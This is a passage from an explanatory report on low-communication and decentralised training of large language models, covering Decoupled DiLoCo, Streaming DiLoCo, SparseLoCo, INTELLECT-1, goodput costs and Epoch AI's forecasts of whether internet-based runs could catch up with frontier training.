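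The learners' changes point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged, and the average gets smaller as the number of learners grows. Google's engineers solved this by averaging the size and direction of the changes separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised a small model's average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests.

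A learner that has been down for a long time copies the current model from a healthy one and then catches up on the fragments it missed. The healthy learner keeps training while it sends the copy, whereas in elastic data parallelism the whole system has to wait for the transfer.

### What fewer interruptions are worth

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated clusters of up to 2.4 million chips and measured their goodput, the share of time spent on useful work. Dividing the price of a chip-hour by the goodput gives the cost of a useful chip-hour. The table compares one elastic system against 16 learners, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour.

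| Simulated chips | Elastic goodput | 16-learner goodput | Elastic cost | 16-learner cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 99% | $2.27 | $2.02 | 11% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 96% | $2.90 | $2.08 | 28% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 86% | $5.00 | $2.33 | 53% |

These are large savings, but they depend on how often chips fail. Google's engineers assumed one interruption per chip per year, a rate they call aggressive. Meta's Llama run used around 16,000 GPUs and had about eight unexpected interruptions a day, or one per chip every five and a half years. At that rate, 150,000 chips would have as many interruptions as about 27,000 chips in Google's simulation.

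As a rule of thumb for such cases, Google's engineers say that a system with N learners has about the same goodput as a single system with 1/N as many chips. By this rule, an elastic system of 150,000 chips as reliable as Meta's would already reach a goodput of about 97%, so Decoupled DiLoCo could save about 3%. The saving would reach 11% only with more than 800,000 such chips.

The gain in goodput also depends on which system is used for comparison. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, Douillard (2026) compares a goodput of 88% with 27% for conventional training, in a simulation with eight learners and 1.2 million chips. That conventional system can't drop broken chips and carry on. An elastic system, which can, reached 58% in the same simulation.

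This saving comes from the training method and doesn't require more than one data centre. A company could split a cluster in a single building into learners and lose just as little time to failures.

Companies can also make a single synchronous cluster more reliable. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes a network design for clusters of well over 100,000 GPUs. It spreads each transfer over many paths and routes data around broken links, so many network faults no longer interrupt training. OpenAI and Microsoft use it in their largest training clusters and have trained their latest frontier models with it. It doesn't help when a chip fails, but Decoupled DiLoCo saves less when a cluster has fewer interruptions.

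### Model quality

Google's engineers only simulated the millions of chips. They trained real models on about a thousand chips and imitated the failures by removing groups of chips and shrinking the batches to match. This tests whether the method harms learning, but not whether the system would run smoothly on a million chips.

The largest test of learning under failures used a 5-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion training tokens. With the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, the model trained by eight learners averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 69.7 for the one trained with elastic data parallelism. On image tests, the eight-learner model scored 58.6 and the other scored 59.4.

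In another set of tests, run without failures on models of different sizes, Decoupled DiLoCo matched ordinary training on text but was slightly worse on images. A 5-billion-parameter model scored 47.2 on image tests instead of 49.3, and a 9-billion-parameter model scored 55.3 instead of 56.2. Longer training seemed to help. With 1.3 trillion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly better on both text and images than one trained the ordinary way.

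Scores on individual tests varied a lot, so differences of a point or two in the averages may mean little. After the same light fine-tuning, the 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners scored 35.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the conventional model scored 23.8. But on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the eight-learner model scored 18.6 and the conventional model 21.4.

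Using 16 learners gave the best goodput but a somewhat weaker model. In a test with 2.4 million simulated chips, going from 8 to 16 learners raised goodput from 80% to 86%. The average text score of a 2-billion-parameter model fell from 54.6 to 53.4, and its image score fell from 37.3 to 34.3. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect the loss in quality to shrink with larger models and longer training.

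Any loss of quality reduces the saving, because the developer has to train longer to make up for it. With 150,000 chips and Google's assumed failure rate, 16 learners would lose their cost advantage over an elastic system if they needed 12.5% more computation. If the chips were as reliable as Meta's, about 3% more would be enough.

### Older chips and idle chips

Cheaper hardware is also part of the case for large companies, because learners don't have to run at the same speed. In an ordinary synchronous run, fast chips have to wait for slow ones, so companies usually train on identical chips. Google's engineers combined two generations of its TPU chips in one run. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the engineers then added further random variation in speed.

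When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. With a quorum of one and a grace window, it rose to 100%, and the model's text and image scores stayed about the same. Without the grace window, the average image score fell from 37.0 to 25.7, because the synchroniser usually combined updates from only one learner at a time.

The method also lets a company add chips for part of a run, for example at night, when fewer people use its AI services. Google's engineers simulated a run with four permanent learners and up to 12 temporary ones, available for half of the computation. The run finished in 62% of the usual time. That is almost exactly the best possible result, since half the work ran at the normal speed and the other half at four times that speed. Conventional training with the same temporary chips took 80% of the usual time, because it had to pause whenever chips joined.

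Each run in this test did the same total computation, so the temporary chips saved time but not chip-hours. They save money only if they would otherwise have been idle. In that case the company pays little more than the electricity for their share of the work, about 37.5% of the run's computing. As with the data-centre chips used for Covenant-72B, there is little saving if the owner could have rented them out or used them for something else. Douillard writes that the method can turn "stranded resources into useful capacity" and extend the useful life of older chips, but doesn't estimate how many idle chips Google has or what using them would save.

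### Distance and fibre

Low-communication methods could also let a company link its sites without building a new network. Douillard, Rush and colleagues calculated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight sites, with one-second training steps. Ordinary data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3. Compressing the learners' changes from 16 bits per value to 4 reduces Decoupled DiLoCo's requirement to 0.84 gigabits per second. In a separate test, compressing to 4 bits raised the model's loss by only 0.09%, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

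Google tested the method by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across four regions of the US. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard says is achievable with existing links between data centres. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in one data centre, because each exchange finished within a single training step.

Google advertises this run as more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. Like 0G Labs' 357-fold speedup, that figure compares two methods on the same slow network. Google's engineers had reserved no extra bandwidth for the conventional run, and they call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would arrange enough bandwidth in advance. With good links, NVIDIA's two-site test lost less than 4% of its speed using conventional synchronisation, although it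 had only about 1,500 GPUs at each site.

Training may also need less from each fibre than ordinary traffic does. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that trained separately and exchanged updates over long-distance fibre. On a very small task, 5 bits per value were enough to keep the rise in loss below 1%. A 1,000 km link could carry three times as many values at 5 bits each as at the usual 16.

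Engineers normally design such links to work 99.999% of the time, but the training in Reddy's simulation could miss 2% of its exchanges with little harm. Designing for this lower standard increased the link's capacity by only 6%. Each block of 32 values shared a scaling factor, and these few bits did have to arrive intact. An error rate of one in a million in the scaling factors ruined the training of a 70-million-parameter language model. The models were tiny, and Reddy did not train the language model to completion, so a frontier run could have quite different requirements.

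Better use of fibre can't save much money in Epoch AI's design, where the entire network accounts for less than 1% of the total cost. It matters more to a company that wants to use spare chips at sites with ordinary connections, which could then start training without laying new fibre.

### What companies say about training across sites

Microsoft has been the most open about its plans. In October 2025 it began operating a data centre near Atlanta, one of its Fairwater AI sites, and the following month it announced a dedicated fibre network to link Atlanta with a site in Wisconsin and others across the US. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the availability of land and power makes it attractive, "and at this point necessary", to spread the work across locations. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its Azure cloud business, said training now required "not just one datacenter,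 not two, but multiples of that".

The company says that linking sites will let it finish jobs in weeks instead of months. The speedup would come mainly from using more chips at once, and using twice as many chips for half as long costs about the same.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) mentions some savings, but they come from the design of individual sites. The power supply in Atlanta is reliable enough that Microsoft doesn't need backup generators and batteries for its GPUs, and the site uses standard network switches instead of more expensive proprietary ones. Microsoft also expects to keep more of its chips busy by using its network to move different kinds of work between sites. This could lower the cost of each useful chip-hour, but the company gives no figure.

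The individual sites are still enormous. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta cost $24.1 billion and has 636 megawatts of power for its computers, and that OpenAI probably trains models there. The Wisconsin site officially opened only in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). The linked network was therefore still under construction when Microsoft announced it, and the announcement included no measurements from a run across the two sites.

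Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 with data parallelism across several nearby data-centre buildings, according to Epoch AI, which guesses that there were two to four. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, expected Google to combine four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska into a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Three of the campuses are about 15 miles apart and the fourth is about 50 miles away, so Google could link them with far less fibre than Epoch AI's ring would need.

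Google's April 2026 announcement of Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by covering training between distant regions. Douillard calls the method practical for "production-level" pretraining, though the largest cross-region run in the announcement trained the 12-billion-parameter model. The announcement doesn't name any released model that Google trained this way.

Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all present training across sites as a way to use more chips or to keep them working. None of them claims in these announcements that doing so makes training cheaper than in a single data centre with enough power.

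## The case that frontier training stays in large company-owned clusters

Sceptics of internet training expect the largest runs to stay with companies such as Google and Microsoft, which own their data centres and the fibre between them. They doubt that others could gather enough chips, or would have a reason to spread them out if they did, and these doubts matter more to their argument than the price of a chip-hour.

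Epoch AI made this case most fully in December 2025, after examining more than 100 papers on decentralised training. It concluded that training a frontier model over the internet is probably feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power to do so this decade.

### A harder way to train

Epoch AI calls internet training "a strictly harder engineering task" than centralised training. Any method that works over slow links also works inside a data centre, but not the other way round. The organiser of an internet run also has to manage mismatched machines that come and go, and strangers who may submit bad work. Epoch AI expects engineers to overcome those two problems and considers bandwidth more important.

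Ege Erdil, then also a researcher at Epoch AI, was more pessimistic about bandwidth. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, he argues that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible. Every connection along a route adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, and long routes have more connections. Light also travels through fibre at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. As models grow, chips must exchange more data.

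The objection applies most strongly to methods that synchronise at every step. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, synchronised once every 100 steps and sent 8 bits per value. Epoch AI calculates that sending 4 bits per value, and only a quarter of the values, would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, so such a run would use about 64 times the computation. INTELLECT-1's training also paused for 7 minutes after every 38 minutes to exchange updates. Exchanging updates while training continues could allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the computation.

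Together these changes would raise training computation from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, still only a thirtieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Synchronising less often would raise the limit further but somewhat reduce the model's quality. Nobody has yet shown that all these methods work together at that scale, but Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will be the limiting factor soon.

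The companies with the most money can afford efficient data centres, so they have little reason to try training over the internet, which is harder. Google and Meta have published a lot of research on low-communication training, but Epoch AI attributes much of their interest to reusing older hardware and coping with failures. That leaves internet training to smaller organisations, which are the least able to pay for as many chips as a frontier model needs.

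Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could oversee AI computing, told the publication Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough computing for a frontier model, even if a training run used several sites. Better training methods would let those companies spread their chips out without giving anyone else more chips.

Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, draws on his time designing training clusters at Microsoft to dispute the need for giant ones. He argues that huge models proved painful to train and expensive to use, and that smaller, better-designed models have overtaken them. He thinks companies are finishing their enormous sites mostly because they committed to them years ago.

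Lockwood looked at a couple of dozen production runs and found that developers seemed to prefer hours or days on many chips to weeks or months on fewer. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000. Engineers then don't have to watch it around the clock for weeks, and they find out sooner if the model is going to fail. Training over the internet loses both advantages because slow connections make the run take longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, also shows that the computation used to train frontier language models is still rising fivefold a year.

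### The gap at the end of 2025

The largest finished training runs over the internet in Epoch AI's study were INTELLECT-1, Pluralis Research's 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model and Nous Research's Consilience 40B. They used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The often-quoted gap of 1,000 times therefore compares Grok 4 with the top of that range, and INTELLECT-1 used less than 1/8,000 of Grok 4's compute.

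Epoch AI compared the largest active decentralised network, Templar, with Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Templar, where Covenant AI was training Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Fairwater could reach roughly 300 times that, about 3 × 10²⁰, assuming 30% model FLOP utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic.

The Templar figure looks high. Clark put the number of peers at about 20, each with eight B200 chips. Divided among those 160 chips, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is 5.6 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which exceeds a B200's peak of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit arithmetic. More peers may have been active when Epoch AI took its reading, since BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) counts more than 70 miners over the whole run. With 160 chips at the same 30% MFU, the gap would have been about 1,400 times.

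### How long catching up would take

Internet runs started from almost nothing and have grown quickly. Epoch AI found a 600,000-fold increase in their computation since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the time to close the gap would be

Years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(decentralised growth ÷ frontier growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a gap of 1,000, this is ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5), or 5.0 years. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. Each doubling of the gap adds only six months, so the starting point matters much less than the growth rates.

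The 20-fold rate is the more doubtful of the two. A 600,000-fold increase works out to 20-fold a year over about four and a half years, but only 14-fold a year over five. For frontier runs, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year. The table shows how many years it would take to close a 1,000-fold gap at different rates.

| Decentralised growth per year | Frontier grows 4× | Frontier grows 5× | Frontier grows 6× |
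|---|---|---|---|
| 30× | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 20× | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 14× | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10× | 7.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| 7× | 12.3 | 20.5 | 44.8 |

If the networks' growth slowed from 20-fold to 10-fold a year, they would take twice as long to catch up, and at fivefold they never would. Even with the same amount of computation, they might not produce an equally good model, because synchronising rarely among many participants lowers quality.

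The calculation also assumes that both trends continue for five years. By then a frontier run would use about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 30 times as much as Epoch AI's hypothetical ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites. At least one of the trends will probably not last that long.

Slower growth in frontier training would help decentralised networks catch up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that growth could slow within a few years, once the leading companies are using most of the world's AI chips and can expand only as fast as manufacturers produce more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If frontier runs slowed to that rate while internet runs kept growing 20-fold a year, the gap would close in 3.3 years. But a chip shortage severe enough to slow OpenAI would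 also make it hard for a volunteer network to expand.

### Where the chips could come from

To judge how far the networks could grow, Epoch AI compared them with the world's idle AI chips, the volunteer project Folding@home and Bitcoin mining.

Idle chips are the largest potential source of compute for decentralised training. Epoch AI counted AI chips worldwide equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, while the largest data centres held about 300,000, or less than 2%. It did not estimate how much training the worldwide stock could do. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 30% model FLOP utilisation (MFU) the whole stock could do about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. A little over 1% of the chips could therefore match Grok 4's training compute in that time.

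Nobody knows how many of those chips are idle, or for how long at a time. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. But other companies were using much of the rest to recommend posts and adverts, run openly available models, and generate images and video. Supply was also tight, and the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

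Leading developers compete for spare capacity too. When xAI rented out its Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, Anthropic took all of it, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A decentralised network would have to outbid such developers or use chips they don't want.

Folding@home suggests a much lower limit. A 100-day training run at the peak speed its volunteers reached in 2020 would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI notes that this is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and other models of that generation. It is about a twenty-fourth of what Grok 4 used.

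Even that estimate is generous in assuming that the project would sustain its peak speed for 100 days and that all of it would go into useful training. Folding@home divided its work into simulations that computers could run separately, whereas machines training one model have to exchange updates. On the other hand, the estimate is based on devices from 2020, and the same number of volunteers would have faster ones today.

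Bitcoin suggests a much higher limit, because it pays its miners. Epoch AI valued the network's machines and infrastructure at about $30 billion, by multiplying its roughly 943 units of capacity by one mining company's estimate that each costs $30 million to build. The same money would buy a data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as much compute as Grok 4 used.

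This compares only budgets, because Bitcoin machines can't train AI models. The mining company's figure is also the cost of new equipment in late 2024, not what miners paid over the years. Miners work almost independently, so they lose little by being far apart, whereas $30 billion of AI chips would achieve more in one place. That sum is also close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Fairwater Atlanta alone cost, so a decentralised network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's would only match one site that Microsoft already runs.

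Epoch AI concludes from the comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training runs also became longer, the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as before. Epoch AI also says the current growth rate could last three to six years.

Those figures are inconsistent. At 20-fold a year, internet runs would grow 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. If the same increases took three to six years, growth would be only about fourfold a year, slower than the frontier, so the gap would widen. At either rate, the networks would reach the limits suggested by Folding@home and Bitcoin before they caught up.

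Training for longer can't make up the difference indefinitely, because chips and training methods improve every year and a developer who starts later can overtake one who started early with older equipment. Epoch AI uses this trade-off to estimate how long a training run can usefully last.

### The supporters' reply

Supporters answer that sceptics have underestimated this field before. Gensyn calls the objection that decentralised training doesn't suit current methods "increasingly outdated". Their view has some support, since internet runs have grown far faster than frontier runs and Covenant-72B has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI itself now expects far larger internet runs to be technically possible.

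Brukhman, the CoinFund founder, goes further in Fair Observer, describing decentralised networks as a third competitor in the race between the US and China, "closing the gap faster than either". Epoch AI's growth rates suggest that the networks were closing the gap in 2025, but his claim that they are training "frontier-scale models" was wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

Growth in 2026 seems to have fallen behind the trend. At 20-fold growth a year, the largest training run over the internet would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B, finished in March, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. That is within the range Epoch AI had already reported.

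After Covenant AI left Bittensor, the subnet's next operators planned a model with a trillion parameters, according to an April description by BlockEden.xyz. The model they completed in August, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 8.6 billion parameters. Miners competed to improve it. Each took the current best version, trained it further on their own hardware and submitted the result, which replaced the old version only if it predicted text measurably better. Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challengers succeeded.

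Teutonic-I averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, although it has less than an eighth as many parameters. Dendrite Holdings hasn't identified the training data or said whether anyone checked it for test questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress. It is even weaker evidence that training over the internet can scale up, because the miners trained separately instead of combining their computing power in a single run. More than 90% of submissions added nothing to the final model.

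Epoch AI doesn't appear to have revised its forecast during 2026, and other observers broadly share it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, answers "Probably not" to the question of whether an internet run could ever rival the computation of a frontier run. He co-founded Anthropic, which competes at the frontier, but he treats the rapid growth of internet runs as important. About five companies can afford to train a competitive model, and he thinks pooling computing power could let universities, governments and independent groups build larger models than they could alone.

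Even researchers who favour decentralisation accept much of the sceptics' case. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen's survey of alternatives to concentrated AI, based on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. They also argue that these alternatives don't have to match the frontier to be worth building.

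## How much extra computing low-communication training needs

The earlier worked example assumed that a distributed run needs 1.3 times as much computation as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. When machines merge their progress only occasionally, the model usually learns less from each operation. How much less depends on how many copies of the model train separately, how long they go between merges and how large the model is.

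### How DiLoCo works

Most low-communication methods build on one that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind described in *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication. As in ordinary data parallelism, each participant has its own copy of the model, here called a replica. A round has five stages:

1. All k replicas start from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps alone, using a standard optimisation algorithm called AdamW, and ends with its own parameters, θᵢ.
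3. Each replica calculates how far its parameters moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The replicas exchange these changes and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k.
5. An outer step treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters:

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here α is the outer learning rate, which sets the step size. The momentum m is a running total of past changes, and β controls how slowly they fade from that total.

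Suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 in one replica and 0.94 in another. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If α is 0.4, β is 0.9 and no momentum has built up yet, the outer step subtracts 0.4 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.061. Both replicas begin the next round at 0.939. If the average change is 0.08 again, momentum increases the second outer step to about 0.087.

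The replicas exchange data once every H steps instead of after every step, which cuts traffic by a factor of H. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters might train for 25,000 steps of a million tokens each, on home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second. At 16 bits per parameter, each upload of the model's changes is 16 gigabits and takes about four and a half minutes. Uploading after every step would take 77 days in total. Uploading once every 100 steps would require only 250 uploads, which would take 18.5 hours. Training uses 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in both cases.

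Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters. They trained it in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then with eight replicas for another 64,000, merging the replicas every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data parallelism with the same amount of computation reached 15.30. Spending that computation on eight times as many ordinary steps in sequence gave a somewhat better result, 14.72, but took eight times as long as DiLoCo.

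Adding replicas brought little benefit. Every replica took the same number of steps, so a run with 64 replicas used nearly eight times as much computation as a run with 8. Perplexity fell only from 15.08 to 14.95.

### INTELLECT-1

A year later Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1. Thirty contributors lent machines on three continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). The run lasted 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024, and covered 1 trillion tokens. It began with 4 machines and grew to as many as 14, each with eight H100s.

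Each round of 100 inner steps took about 38 minutes. The time then needed to exchange the 8-bit changes depended on where the machines were.

| Location of machines | Median time to synchronise | Compute utilisation | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange, for comparison | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| US | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| US and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| US, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

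In the worldwide configuration, synchronising added nearly 8 minutes to each round, so the machines needed about 20% more chip-hours than they would have without waiting. Connections were also erratic, and some exchanges took twice as long as the median. The machines passed data around a ring, and Prime Intellect's software kept reordering the ring to avoid the slowest links.

The run also lost time when machines joined or left. Each new machine had to copy the model from another, and the rest of the network paused for the 30 to 60 minutes this took. When 4 of 12 machines dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team returned to a saved copy of the model. With 14 machines working throughout at 36% MFU, the computation would have taken about 17 days. The run took more than twice as long, probably because fewer machines were available for much of it.

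INTELLECT-1's performance was roughly comparable to that of models Meta trained centrally in 2023. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, compared with 35.1% for LLaMA-7B and 46.9% for LLaMA-13B, which were also trained on 1 trillion tokens. On HellaSwag it scored 72.3%, below LLaMA-7B's 78.2%. Fine-tuning raised its MMLU score to 49.9%, but the fine-tuning used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model that Meta trained centrally.

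Epoch AI judges INTELLECT-1 about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained with a similar amount of computation at around the same time, and concludes that the loss from low-communication methods looks modest. The comparison is loose because the Qwen model specialises in code. Nobody trained the same model on the same data in a single data centre, so the run can't show how much DiLoCo reduced quality.

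### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, the replicas send everything at once and wait for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to this method.

They divided the model into fragments of three layers and staggered the exchanges. With two fragments and 100 inner steps between exchanges, for example, one fragment synchronises at steps 100 and 200 and the other at 150 and 250. This spreads out the traffic without reducing the total, so a 24-layer model, which has eight fragments, needs only an eighth of the peak bandwidth.

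The replicas also keep training during an exchange. Each replica has taken further steps by the time the result arrives, so it averages the incoming values with its current ones. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

The third change was to send each value in 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its approximate size. The replicas still use full precision when adding up the values they receive, and the researchers found no loss of quality.

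The table shows how each change affects the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. The figures come from the paper's simulation of a 10-billion-parameter model with 100 inner steps.

| Method | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 268 |
| DiLoCo | 34 |
| DiLoCo with fragments | 13 |
| Fragments and overlap | 6.2 |
| Fragments, overlap and 4-bit values | 1.4 |

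Not all of these changes work on their own. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of overlap without fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper.

### SparseLoCo

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which sends only a few per cent of the changes to the model's weights. Sarfi works at Covenant AI, and Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B.

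Each replica keeps a buffer, e, of changes that it hasn't yet sent. After its inner steps it does three things:

e ← βe + Δ

sent = Q(top-k(e))

e ← e − sent

The first line adds the new changes to the leftovers from earlier rounds, which shrink by 5% each round. Top-k selection then picks the largest entries, for example 128 from each block of 4,096 parameters, or about 3%. Q rounds each of these to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The last line keeps whatever the replica didn't send, including the rounding error, a technique called error feedback. Small changes to a parameter that go in the same direction every round add up in the buffer until they are large enough to send.

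Each upload also has to include which parameters the values belong to. At this setting, these positions take 6.6 bits per value after compression, more than three times as much as the values themselves. Even so, each upload for the 1-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would be only 34 megabytes. That takes about 4.5 seconds on the home connection, or 19 minutes for all 250 uploads.

Each peer in Covenant AI's system downloads more than it uploads, because it fetches every other peer's message. With 20 peers, each one downloads about 640 megabytes a round. Sarfi and colleagues measured how long a whole exchange took with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it averaged 12 seconds after about four and a half minutes of computing.

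The paper's main test used a 512-million-parameter model, eight workers (the paper's term for replicas) and 15 inner steps. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70, almost the same as the 2.69 of ordinary data parallelism, while DiLoCo reached 2.76. Each SparseLoCo worker uploaded about 2.8 gigabytes over the whole run, compared with 2.5 terabytes for data parallelism.

Sending less produced a better model than DiLoCo, and the researchers think this is partly because the buffer takes over the role of DiLoCo's momentum. Momentum matters a great deal to DiLoCo, whose loss rose to 2.87 without it. The researchers also suggest that sending only the largest changes reduces interference between workers.

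### Less traffic is not less computing

Cutting communication 100-fold leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged, so it doesn't make training 100 times cheaper. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens twice, once with data parallelism and once with Streaming DiLoCo. Both runs reached a loss of 2.45, but Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 400 times less data.

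They estimate that on a link of 1 gigabit per second, data parallelism would take 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo would take 8.75 hours. With unlimited bandwidth, data parallelism would take 6.75 hours. Streaming DiLoCo is therefore about 125 times as fast as data parallelism on the slow link, but takes about 30% longer than data parallelism would on an ideal network. At the same hourly price for chips, the distributed run would cost about 30% more.

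Low-communication training can save even less inside a data centre. Suppose a run takes 100 hours, with the chips computing for 90 and waiting for data for 10. Cutting the waiting time 100-fold shortens the run to 90.1 hours, a saving of about 10%. But if the new method also needs 1.25 times as much computation, the run takes about 113 hours and becomes more expensive.

### The DiLoCo scaling laws

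Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how DiLoCo's quality changes with model size and the number of replicas. The team, also at Google, trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using 20 tokens of text per parameter and 30 inner steps. They tuned the batch size and learning rates separately for each method. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters using settings predicted from the smaller ones.

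| Parameters | Loss, data parallelism | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

The gaps look tiny, but small differences in loss are expensive to close. For data parallelism, Charles and colleagues found that loss falls in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. The amount of text grows with the model, so computation grows with N². This gives a way to convert losses into computation:

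Extra-compute factor = (distributed loss ÷ centralised loss)^(2 ÷ 0.0953)

The exponent is about 21, so making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 23% more computation. With eight replicas, the extra computation shrinks as models grow. The 35-million-parameter model needs 2.23 times as much computation, compared with 1.62 times at 180 million, 1.42 times at 550 million and 1.25 times at 2.4 billion.

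It is less clear that the penalty eventually disappears. With four replicas, the factor stays at about 1.06 for models of 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters. But with two replicas, DiLoCo slightly outperforms data parallelism at all three sizes.

Part of DiLoCo's advantage comes from its outer step, which adds momentum every 30 steps even when there is only one replica and nothing to merge. This lowered the 2.4-billion-parameter model's loss to 2.317, equivalent to saving about 8% of the computation. A developer with one data centre could use the same method. Eight replicas need 1.36 times as much computation as this single-replica version, compared with 1.25 times as much as training without DiLoCo.

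### From 8 replicas to 10,000

Epoch AI reads the same study as showing that going from 1 replica to 8 is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training computation. It then extends the trend to 10,000 replicas, which might represent a network of small machines, and gets a factor of 6. The calculation assumes a power law:

Extra-compute factor = M^0.195

where M is the number of replicas. The exponent is the one that gives 1.5 for eight replicas. Each doubling then raises the computation needed by about 14%, whether it is from 4 replicas to 8 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

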